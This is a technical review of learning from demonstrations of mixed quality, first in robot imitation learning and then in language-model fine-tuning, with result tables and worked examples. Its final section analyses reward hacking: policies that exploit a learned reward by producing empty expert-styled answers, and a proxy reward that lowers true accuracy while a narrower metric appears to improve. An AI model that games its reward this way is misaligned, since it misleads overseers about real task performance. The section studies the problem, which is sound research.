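On the machine-generated data, BCQ did better than plain cloning, with 91% against 65% on Lift and 75% against 65% on Can. Many earlier experiments took their demonstrations from saved copies of an RL agent, and their results may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method learns from human demonstrations.

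Offline RL also performed poorly in a test that should have suited it. One operator recorded two trajectories from each of 100 starting positions, one that put the can in the bin and one that threw it outside. The rewards marked which trajectories failed, yet BCQ succeeded only 45% of the time and CQL 6%, compared with 64% for plain cloning.

Mandlekar and colleagues' absolute scores are dated. In 2023, Chi and colleagues reported higher scores on the same datasets with diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it step by step into an action. The earlier scores are also optimistic, because Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported its best result. Choosing the final version of the policy instead, or the version with the lowest error on held-out recordings, lowered the success rate by a relative 10% to 100%.

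### What the worse operators add

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained on subsets of the six operators, with 100 demonstrations from each skill group.

| Operators | Can, cloning | Can, BC-RNN | Square, cloning | Square, BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| Better | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| Better and worse | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| Better and adequate | 91 | 100 | 57 | 74 |
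| All six | 86 | 100 | 53 | 78 |

Adding the worse operators' data to the better operators' data hurt plain cloning but helped BC-RNN. Removing the two beginners' data from the full Square dataset raised plain cloning from 53% to 57% and lowered BC-RNN from 78% to 74%. The differences are small, and each figure is an average of three training runs, but BC-RNN did at least as well with the worse operators' data as without it in every such comparison.

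Every demonstration in these datasets ends in success, so a policy that cloned them perfectly would never fail. Real clones drift into unfamiliar states. A clumsy demonstration can help because it still succeeds and covers more states than a smooth one, though it is harder to copy.

Memory may help BC-RNN recognise which way of doing the task it has started and stick with it, instead of switching between operators' styles at every step. The form of the policy's output also matters. BC-RNN's output can represent several distinct actions, and replacing it with a single action reduced success on the mixed Transport data by 58% in relative terms, probably because the single output averaged incompatible actions.

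### Using a small set of good demonstrations

Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) and DemoDICE both combine a large mixed dataset with a small set of good demonstrations. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* that using these methods requires knowing that the small set is optimal. The remaining demonstrations don't need scores or rankings.

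DWBC trains a discriminator to distinguish the good set from the mixed one, then gives more weight to actions that resemble the good set. It is similar to the confidence-weighted adversarial methods but works offline. Suppose the good set at the junction consists of A's trips and the mixed set is the even mix. The best discriminator gives Left a score *D* of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 and Right a score of 0.2. Using the odds *D*/(1−*D*) as weights gives 1.5 and 0.25, the same weights that correct confidence scores produced, so the clone again earns 9.2. DWBC's own weighting formula differs in detail.

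DemoDICE matches occupancy measures offline. It looks for a policy that minimises

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_good) + η·KL(ρ_π‖ρ_mixed),

where the first term favours behaviour like the good set and the second keeps the learner close to behaviour that the recordings cover. With η = 1, the learner at the junction goes Left 79% of the time and earns 8.29. With η = 0.1, it goes Left 88% of the time and earns 9.07. In longer tasks, the solution has to be a valid occupancy measure, so an action can receive a high weight because it leads back to states in the good set.

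In both cases the good set is the target, so the learner does no better than A at the junction. The mixed set is useful because a few good demonstrations leave most states uncovered.

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on eight simulated tasks, including driving, pushing blocks and controlling a robot hand. It also tested ILID, which selects recorded behaviour that leads to states like those in the good set, then clones both that behaviour and the good set. The table gives success rates for four tasks and the average over all eight.

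| Method | Sweep | Box-Close | BlockPush | Relocate | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, good set only | 76 | 55 | 34 | 71 | 72 |
| DWBC | 66 | 65 | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| DemoDICE | 68 | 82 | 4 | 65 | 70 |
| ILID | 92 | 70 | 28 | 81 | 75 |
| Cloning with critiques | 90 | 80 | 47 | 71 | 79 |
| Diffusion policy, good set only | 94 | 65 | 84 | 67 | 79 |
| Diffusion policy with critiques | 97 | 69 | 88 | 78 | 83 |

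On average, DWBC and DemoDICE did slightly worse than cloning that ignored the mixed data. Both did particularly badly on BlockPush, where a robot can push two blocks to two targets in several valid ways. Yang and colleagues suggest that weighting data by its resemblance to an expert's is brittle in such tasks, since a good action may not resemble the few good examples. Switching from an ordinary clone to a diffusion policy raised success on BlockPush by 49 points, far more than any method for handling mixed data did.

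Offline RL also looks better here than in the 2021 study. CQL averaged 16% over the eight tasks, but EDP, which combines offline RL with a diffusion policy, averaged 78%.

Wang and colleagues propose repairing poor demonstrations instead of weighting them. They train a diffusion model on the good set, add random noise to each poor state-action pair, and use the model to remove the noise. Too little noise leaves the original mistake in place, while too much turns the pair into a copy of something in the good set and loses the extra coverage that the poor demonstrations provide. The method assumes that a poor demonstration is a disturbed version of a good one, which is more plausible for errors caused by a shaky hand than for a driver who consistently takes the wrong road.

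### Critiques of individual actions

Yang and colleagues published a method in July 2026 that labels each recorded action in words. Each three-part label states how far the task has progressed, whether the action is a good one and how the robot should move. A program writes the labels by choosing phrases from a fixed pool, based on measurements such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper.

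A small language model then learns to predict the label from the state and action, using both good and poor demonstrations. The policy clones the good demonstrations, with an extra penalty when its action makes the expert's label less likely than the expert's own action would. For example, if the policy moves away from a lid it should grasp, the label for a correct approach becomes improbable, and the penalty pushes the action back toward the lid. The finished policy does not include the language model.

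Critiques raised the average from 72% to 79% for ordinary clones and from 79% to 83% for diffusion policies. The clones averaged only 73% when the labels were reduced to a single reward, and 74% when categories for the same three parts replaced the words. The categories did at least as well as the words on some tasks, including Box-Close, so the advantage of language over other detailed labels is less clear than the advantage of detailed labels over a single number.

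The labels' accuracy matters more than their wording. When the researchers shuffled the labels between actions, success on Box-Close fell from 80% to 56%, about the same as cloning without labels. Success was 55% with labels from the general-purpose model o4-mini, which matched the program's labels on progress 52% of the time but on movement only 19% of the time. Much of the quality information therefore comes from the person who wrote the task-specific rules, as it does when a designer lists the relevant costs.

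### Selecting by outcome

If the recordings include returns, the simplest approach is to keep the best trajectories and clone them. This is filtered cloning. Return-conditioned cloning keeps everything and gives the policy each trajectory's return as an additional input, so that a user can later request a high return. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example. Value-weighted cloning keeps everything too, but maximises

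Σ *w*(*s*,*a*)·log π(*a*|*s*),

where the weight *w* is larger for better actions. A common choice is exp(advantage/τ). The advantage is how much more an action earns than the average for that state, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour better actions.

All three can favor an action that did well only by luck. Suppose Right instead gives a return of 20 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so its mean is still 2, while Left still always gives 10. Among 100 trips from the even mix, 60 go Left and get 10, 4 go Right and get 20, and 36 go Right and get 0. Keeping only trips with returns above 10 leaves the four lucky Rights, so the clone always goes Right and gets 2 on average.

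| Rule | Left | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole pool | 60% | 6.8 |
| Keep returns above 10 | 0% | 2 |
| Keep the best 10 trips | 60% | 6.8 |
| Keep returns above the pool's average | 94% | 9.5 |
| Exponential weights from each trip's own return, τ = 4 | 54% | 6.3 |
| Exponential weights from each turn's average return, τ = 4 | 92% | 9.3 |

The stricter filters do worse because the highest returns come from luck. Exponential weights based on each trip's own return have the same problem, because one lucky Right gets as much weight as twelve Lefts. Averaging the returns for each direction before weighting removes the effect of luck. A return-conditioned clone goes Right if the user requests a return of 20 and Left if the user requests 10, so requesting 10 earns more on average.

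A careless grasp can hold by luck, and a filter that selects recordings by outcome would then keep it. Collecting more recordings makes the averages more accurate but doesn't fix the filter, because the share of lucky successes stays the same.

RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, uses advantage-conditioned training. A value model learns to estimate how far the robot is from completing the task. The policy trains on good and poor actions, each labelled by whether it did better than the value model predicted, and is given the favourable label at run time. At the junction, comparing each trip's return with the average of 6.8 would label all the Lefts and the four lucky Rights as favourable. The policy would then earn 9.5, as in the fourth row of the table. The labels come from outcomes, so nobody has to grade each action, but someone or something has to record whether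 the robot succeeded.

### Learning from retries

A value model built on the assumption of steady progress can fail to register a mistake within a successful demonstration. If someone drops a block, picks it up again and finishes the stack, the model's value estimate may rise throughout. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (June 2026) addresses this with ReTVL, which trains the value model on operators' retries.

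For ReTVL, an annotator marks only the moment when each correction starts. The value should be lower around that moment than shortly before or after it. ReTVL trains on pairs of moments compared in this way, using the same Bradley-Terry loss that T-REX uses for trajectories. It learns values that rise steadily from 0 to 1 in the parts of successful demonstrations away from retries. It also needs labels showing which demonstrations failed.

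The policy then clones short blocks of actions, weighting each block by how much the value rises during it. The weight increases linearly from 0 at two standard deviations below the average rise to 1 at two above, so a block with an average rise gets 0.5.

Linear weights are less sensitive to luck than exponential ones. At the junction with the lottery, a learner applying the same rule to each trip's return would go Left 78% of the time and earn 8.3.

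The researchers tested ReTVL on a physical robot arm. For each task, they trained the value model on 30 annotated demonstrations and the policy on a separate 200 demonstrations of mixed quality (80 for the spoon task). They compared ReTVL with RECAP-value, their own version of RECAP's value model. RECAP-value used the same weighting rule as ReTVL, so the experiment doesn't test Physical Intelligence's full RECAP method.

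| Task | Unweighted cloning | RECAP-value | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Each method had 20 trials per task, so the difference on block stacking is only three trials. The totals are more convincing, since ReTVL succeeded in 64 of 80 trials and RECAP-value in 50. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would occur in only 1% to 2% of such experiments.

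ReTVL also gave bad actions less weight, as intended. On demonstrations that the researchers had annotated in detail, these actions received an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 from RECAP-value. ReTVL assumes that corrections succeed, so an unsuccessful correction or a deliberate exploratory attempt could distort the weights.

### When the interface limits the demonstrator

Poor controls can make even an expert's demonstrations slow and segmented, as when a joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, use such demonstrations to teach the robot to recognize progress, then let it find its own movements. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

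The reward depends only on states. A network learns to give each demonstrated state a proximity of δᵏ, where *k* is the number of steps left before the goal and δ is slightly below 1. The reward for a move is the increase in proximity. Over a trajectory, these rewards add up to the final proximity minus the initial one, so a fast route earns a higher return than a slow one only because discounting reduces later rewards.

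An earlier version of this approach assigned low proximity to every state outside the demonstrations, which discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues instead look for states on the robot's own trajectory where the network's estimates are reliable, and interpolate between those estimates. If a shortcut leaves the demonstrated path 20 steps from the goal and rejoins it 10 steps from the goal, the state halfway along the shortcut gets the proximity of a state 15 steps from the goal.

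In a grid world, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went along two edges to the opposite corner. The learner could also move diagonally, and only the new method found the diagonal route. On a pick-and-place task with a real arm, a cloned policy took 100 seconds and the new method took 12. The paper calls this ten times faster, though these figures give a factor of about eight. (Li and colleagues' 2026 conference abstract gives 11 seconds.)

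The method trains the robot by RL in simulation before moving to the real arm, so it is not offline. It also requires a clear goal state and demonstrations that reach it. SSRR assumes that demonstrations differ from good behaviour by something like added noise, but slow movement through a joystick is a consistent limitation rather than random error. SSRR failed to learn a successful policy in one of the constrained tasks. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) also lets learners use actions that the demonstrator lacked, but its learner receives a reward from the environment.

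### Does pruning beat learning from poor demonstrations?

The robomimic results are evidence against a general rule of removing the least skilled operators' demonstrations. Those demonstrations succeeded, and BC-RNN benefited from including them. Pruning can work much better when the pool contains behaviour that doesn't accomplish the task.

Yang and colleagues tested this by treating the good set as unknown and selecting stretches of the mixed data with several consecutive actions labeled good. On Sweep, where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, raising the required number of consecutive good actions from two to ten increased the share of expert data from 23% to 84%. A diffusion policy's success rate rose from 66% to 100%, and a plain behavior-cloning policy's rose from 53% to 95%. On Box-Close, the same change raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 56% to 95%, with most of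 the gain coming from the increase from two to three. These filters relied on accurate labels for individual actions, which ordinary recordings don't include.

Removing whole demonstrations can also discard useful behavior. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that one run through a maze can contain both an efficient stretch and a detour. Its method learns a set of short skills from all the data, then uses a small clean set to learn when to apply each one. Deleting every demonstration with a retry would lose the recoveries, which a cloned policy needs when it makes a mistake.

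ReTVL's low weights effectively remove the mistake from training while keeping the recovery. ReTVL clearly did better than weighting all the data equally, but the experiment didn't include a policy trained only on demonstrations without mistakes, so it doesn't show whether keeping the recoveries helped. Results from tutoring software and clinical records suggest something similar. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, found that adding suboptimal trajectories improved the learner when they were ranked by quality and made it worse when they weren't.

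## Demonstrations of uneven quality in language-model training

After a language model has learned to predict a large body of general text, developers usually train it on example prompts paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The responses come from people or stronger models and vary in quality.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes this process as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token appended. SFT maximises the log-probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it, so it is behaviour cloning.

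Because the transitions are known exactly, the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A model that matches the demonstrators' token probabilities everywhere therefore produces each response as often as they do. Sun and van der Schaar show that minimising the forward KL divergence between the demonstrators' and the model's distributions of complete responses gives exactly the SFT objective, so cloning already matches whole trajectories.

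Density matching can still help when the model cannot match the demonstrators everywhere, because the choice of divergence affects which mistakes it makes. Errors can still compound, since the model trains on the demonstrators' text but has to continue its own in use. However, running the policy during training helps a language model less than it helps a robot, which can learn to return to familiar states. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong token stays in the text, so the model can't undo it exactly. It can only write a correction afterwards.

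Pooling also works differently for text. In the hard-shoulder example, the clone mixed the two drivers' actions at every moment because the state didn't show who was driving. A half-finished response, however, contains evidence about its writer, so a good clone continues a careless opening carelessly. It produces responses that are good or bad throughout, in the same proportions as the pool, so their average quality is still the pool's average.

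### Alignment from demonstrations

Sun and van der Schaar use the term "alignment from demonstrations" for training a model to follow people's intentions using example responses instead of preference judgements. Besides SFT, they consider minimising reverse KL, which favours the demonstrators' most common kinds of response. This requires the probability of each response under the demonstrators, which nobody knows. A discriminator can estimate the probability *D* that a response came from the demonstrations, and the reward is then

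*r* = log *D* − log(1−*D*).

With an ideal discriminator, this reward is the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the demonstrators and its probability under the model. Maximising its average minimises the reverse KL divergence. GAIL-style training would alternate between updating the discriminator and the policy, which Sun and van der Schaar consider unstable and computationally demanding for language models. They instead train the reward once and then use it to select responses.

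Sun and van der Schaar fine-tune the model first, then use the fine-tuned model's outputs as good examples and the initial model's outputs as bad ones. They don't use the demonstrations as the good examples because the demonstrators may be human experts or a much stronger model, and a discriminator can identify their writing by its verbs or formatting. The reward would then favour an expert's phrasing whether or not the answer was good. The fine-tuned and initial models write in similar styles, so differences between their outputs are more likely to reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning.

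An ideal discriminator trained this way gives a response a higher reward the more fine-tuning raised its probability. If the initial model chooses Left and Right equally often at the junction, fine-tuning on the even mix gives a reward gap between Left and Right of ln(0.6/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.405, the same as maximum-entropy IRL. Sampling four answers from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one with the highest reward gives Left 97% of the time, for a return of 9.8. After fine-tuning on the uneven mix, the same procedure gives a return of 2.25.

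The result also depends on the initial model, because the method assumes that fine-tuning improved it. If the initial model already chose Left 70% of the time, fine-tuning on the even mix would make Left less likely, so the reward would favour Right and the best of four would earn only 3.04.

The experiments used prompts from two parts of a public dataset, one about avoiding harmful responses and one about being helpful. GPT-4 wrote 25,600 demonstrations for the first part, where the learner was GPT-2, and 42,700 for the second, where the learner was Gemma, a model with 2 billion parameters. GPT-4 also judged the results. The table shows how often it preferred the response that the learned reward scored highest among several to the alternative.

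| Task | Alternative | Learned reward wins | Tie | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Fine-tuned model alone | 68% | 15% | 18% |
| Harmless | Selection by a preference-trained reward | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Helpful | Fine-tuned model alone | 93% | 4% | 3% |
| Helpful | Selection by a preference-trained reward | 32% | 30% | 38% |

Selection clearly improved on the fine-tuned model, and the reward learned from demonstrations was competitive with one learned from preference labels. But GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, so its judgments may partly reflect a preference for text like its own. Because all the demonstrations came from this one strong model, the experiment also doesn't test learning from a mix of good and bad writers.

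### Inverse reinforcement learning on fixed text

Wulfmeier and colleagues start from inverse soft Q-learning (IQLearn), an IRL method that doesn't need a discriminator. They rewrite its loss for each demonstrated token as

−log π(*a*|*s*) + λ·(*V*(*s*) + log π(*a*|*s*) − γ·*V*(*s′*))²,

where *V* is a learned estimate of how valuable a state is. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second links each token to the text that follows it, by penalising a log-probability that doesn't fit the difference in value between the two states. The expression in brackets is, up to scale, the reward the model implicitly gives the token. Setting λ to zero turns the method back into SFT.

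Experiments with T5 models and a PaLM 2 model compared IQLearn and GAIL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. IQLearn improved task performance slightly and response diversity more. On the smallest summarisation datasets, SFT got worse as training continued, while IQLearn did not. GAIL worked with T5 only when it started from a fine-tuned model, and was very hard to stabilise with PaLM 2.

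Adding the model's own samples to the training data barely changed accuracy in mathematics, as expected from the argument about irreversible tokens, but it increased diversity. It also made the implicit rewards more informative. Their rank correlation with a standard quality measure was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for mathematics, perhaps because a solution's score depends entirely on its final number. For SFT, all three correlations were close to zero.

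These results support using IRL on a fixed set of demonstrations, but Wulfmeier and colleagues didn't vary the demonstrations' quality. They mention suboptimal data only as a possible extension.

### Rewards for reasoning

Later work applies adversarial methods to models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) also found that labelling all expert text good and all model text bad encourages a critic to learn style. Their method, R-AIRL, labels a model's response good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it doesn't. The researchers also insert errors into expert reasoning and use the results as bad examples.

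The policy trains on the critic's scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The critic can score a response once at the end, at every fifteenth token, or at every token.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 70.1% correctly after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 85.8% after R-AIRL with a score only at the end of each answer. With a score for every token, R-AIRL reached only 38.4%. Across three models and three datasets, the best of the three R-AIRL versions beat SFT in seven of nine cases. Choosing the best version after seeing the results favours R-AIRL, but the gain on GSM8K is too large for that to explain it.

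R-AIRL is less suited to unreliable demonstrators. If an expert's final answer is wrong, a correct response from the model is treated as a bad example because it differs from the expert's answer.

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) have the critic compare an expert's answer with the model's answer to the same question and either identify the expert's or declare a tie. Allowing ties helps when the two answers are equally good, since GAIL's discriminator can do no better than chance in that case. Their method raised accuracy over the best methods without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on general mathematics. In poetry writing, it raised the win rate against expert poems by 19.1 points. The critic receives full reward for identifying the expert's answer even when the model's is better, so the method depends on the expert being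 worth copying.

### Who can judge quality?

Developers can instead filter the demonstrations before fine-tuning. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes checking format and language, including whether code compiles, and whether a program could verify the final answer. Such checks remove unusable examples, but well-formatted text can still be wrong. *HybridResearcher* (2026) uses a stricter filter. Two large models attempt search and database tasks, and the research agent learns from the attempts that a judge marks correct.

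Another approach lets the model write its own demonstrations. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers each question many times, a program checks the final answers, and the model trains on the correct ones. At the junction, a checker programmed with the better turn would keep only Lefts, so a clone that started from the uneven mix would still earn 10. The method works only if someone knows the answer and the model produces it at least occasionally.

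Learning a reward from preferences requires only a judge who can recognise the better of two responses. The reward model is usually trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, as in T-REX. But a preference doesn't measure absolute quality, so the preferred response can still be a poor demonstration. When Sun and van der Schaar fine-tuned models on only the preferred response from each pair, performance hardly improved.

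| Approach | Source of the quality judgement | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering demonstrations | Format rules, a program or a judge | The filter can recognise bad responses |
| Training on verified answers | A program with the right answers | A correct answer usually comes from good work |
| Learning from preferences | People or models comparing responses | The judge usually picks the better one |
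| Learning a reward from demonstrations | No separate judge | The demonstrations are better than the model's outputs |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with RL, says that imitation can teach anything people can demonstrate but nothing they can only judge, which explains the appeal of the judging methods. Its claim that a model can at best match its demonstrator is too strong, because low-temperature sampling can remove a demonstrator's scattered errors. In Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness test, the fine-tuned GPT-2 also scored higher than the GPT-4 demonstrations, although this may be partly because GPT-4 refused to answer some of the prompts.

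### Verified answers or reinforcement learning?

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared two ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base with the same answer checker. The task was to apply several filters and transformations to a range of integers and report one number. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trained the model on correct answers from a single round of sampling from the base model. GRPO sampled new answers throughout training and used both correct and incorrect ones.

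The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | Verified answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning on each set of prompts and only one for GRPO. This gave fine-tuning one advantage in the comparison, but it still barely changed the accuracy of the model's most likely answers. One likely reason is that filtering for correct answers keeps mostly answers to easy problems. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept were for hard problems.

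Sampling from the improved model in three rounds instead of one raised accuracy on the last set of prompts to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap. Chaudhry's results suggest that fresh samples account for some of GRPO's advantage, but the results cover only one model and one artificial task.

GRPO made the model more reliable without enlarging the set of problems it could solve. With 64 attempts at each of 100 problems, the base model solved 98% at least once, slightly more than the GRPO models did. GRPO seems to have increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already produce, with a checker determining which answers to reinforce.

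### Any correct answer will do

A mathematics question may have millions of acceptable written solutions, so a model can answer well without reproducing the demonstrators' distribution. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat a whole response as one action. They assume the learner has a finite list of scoring rules that includes the true reward, but they assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among good answers.

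Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations can fail in this setting. Suppose one rule accepts only 0 as an answer to every question, and another accepts both 0 and 1. If the first rule is true, a correct demonstrator always answers 0. Both rules fit these demonstrations, so a likelihood-maximising policy that may follow either rule can answer 1 to every new question. An actual network might well continue to answer 0, but maximising likelihood alone doesn't guarantee this.

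Joshi and colleagues' algorithm starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. For each question, it picks the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight, then receives a correct demonstration. It discards the rules that reject the demonstration and doubles the weight of those that accept the demonstration but reject the answer the algorithm picked.

The total weight never increases. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstration, so the discarded weight is at least as large as the added weight. Each mistake doubles the true rule's weight, which can't exceed the initial total, so after *M* mistakes 2ᴹ ≤ |*R*|, where |*R*| is the number of rules. With a million rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it when an answer is wrong.

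For imperfect demonstrators, the algorithm adjusts the weights more gently and never discards a rule. Let Δ be a limit on how far the demonstrator's average reward falls below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *m* demonstrations, the learner's reward falls below the demonstrator's by at most roughly

√(Δ·log|*R*|/*m*) + log|*R*|/*m*,

leaving out constants and the dependence on the confidence level. The guarantee is to do about as well as the demonstrator, however poor, and does not promise to correct the demonstrator's mistakes.

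The junction example shows why. Suppose one rule accepts only Left and the other only Right. The learner can do as well as the even mix under both rules only by copying that mix, so it earns 6.8. The learner in Syed and Schapire's game hedges in the same way when cost functions conflict, and Joshi and colleagues note the close connection.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that imperfect demonstrators can greatly increase the number of demonstrations a learner needs. Halving the permitted shortfall takes about twice as many demonstrations when they are optimal, but can take four times as many when the demonstrators are arbitrary, because the learner may have to detect a slight majority for the better answer.

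This disadvantage disappears if the learner may give two answers and only the better one counts. At the junction, it could offer both turns. A user or checker would then have to choose between them, a judgement the learner would otherwise have to make from the data.

Both papers are purely theoretical. A direct implementation of Joshi and colleagues' algorithm must store a weight for every rule, which is impossible if the rules are all possible settings of a neural network. They leave open whether a practical approximation would outperform SFT.

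### When the policy exploits the reward

A learned reward can give a high score to a good response that no demonstrator wrote, but it can also overrate a bad one. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a good answer 60% of the time, a wrong one 39% of the time, and an empty answer in the experts' style 1% of the time. The learned reward correctly scores good answers above wrong ones, but it gives the empty answer the highest score.

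Keeping the best of four samples yields a good answer 94% of the time and an empty one 4% of the time. With 100 samples, at least one is usually empty, so the share of good answers falls to 37%. RL can lower this share further because each update makes the highest-scoring response more common. Cai and colleagues include a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which limits both this drift and genuine improvement.

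Two of Chaudhry's control experiments show the effect of optimising the wrong reward. The first rewarded any completed response that stated a final answer, correct or not. Almost every response then contained an answer line, but accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. The second used a random reward, and accuracy fell to 47.7%. Each control was a single run. The first reward also raised the accuracy of randomly sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%, so someone who looked only at that measure would have thought the model had become much better at the task.

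Answer checkers also make errors. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, while unit tests for code are limited in what they can check. These errors are probably easier to find and fix than a neural network's preference for a certain style, but answer checkers are available only for tasks where a program can check the work.

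For poems or advice, the alternative to a learned reward is often plain SFT, which reproduces the faults in the demonstrations but doesn't reward the model for finding new ones. Selecting among a fine-tuned model's responses, as Sun and van der Schaar do, is a cautious compromise because every candidate is something the model would already write. Cai and colleagues keep training the critic on the model's latest answers, so it can learn to detect new ways in which the policy exploits the reward. These updates can also penalise an answer for being better than the expert's, because the critic is still trained to distinguish the model's answers from the expert's.
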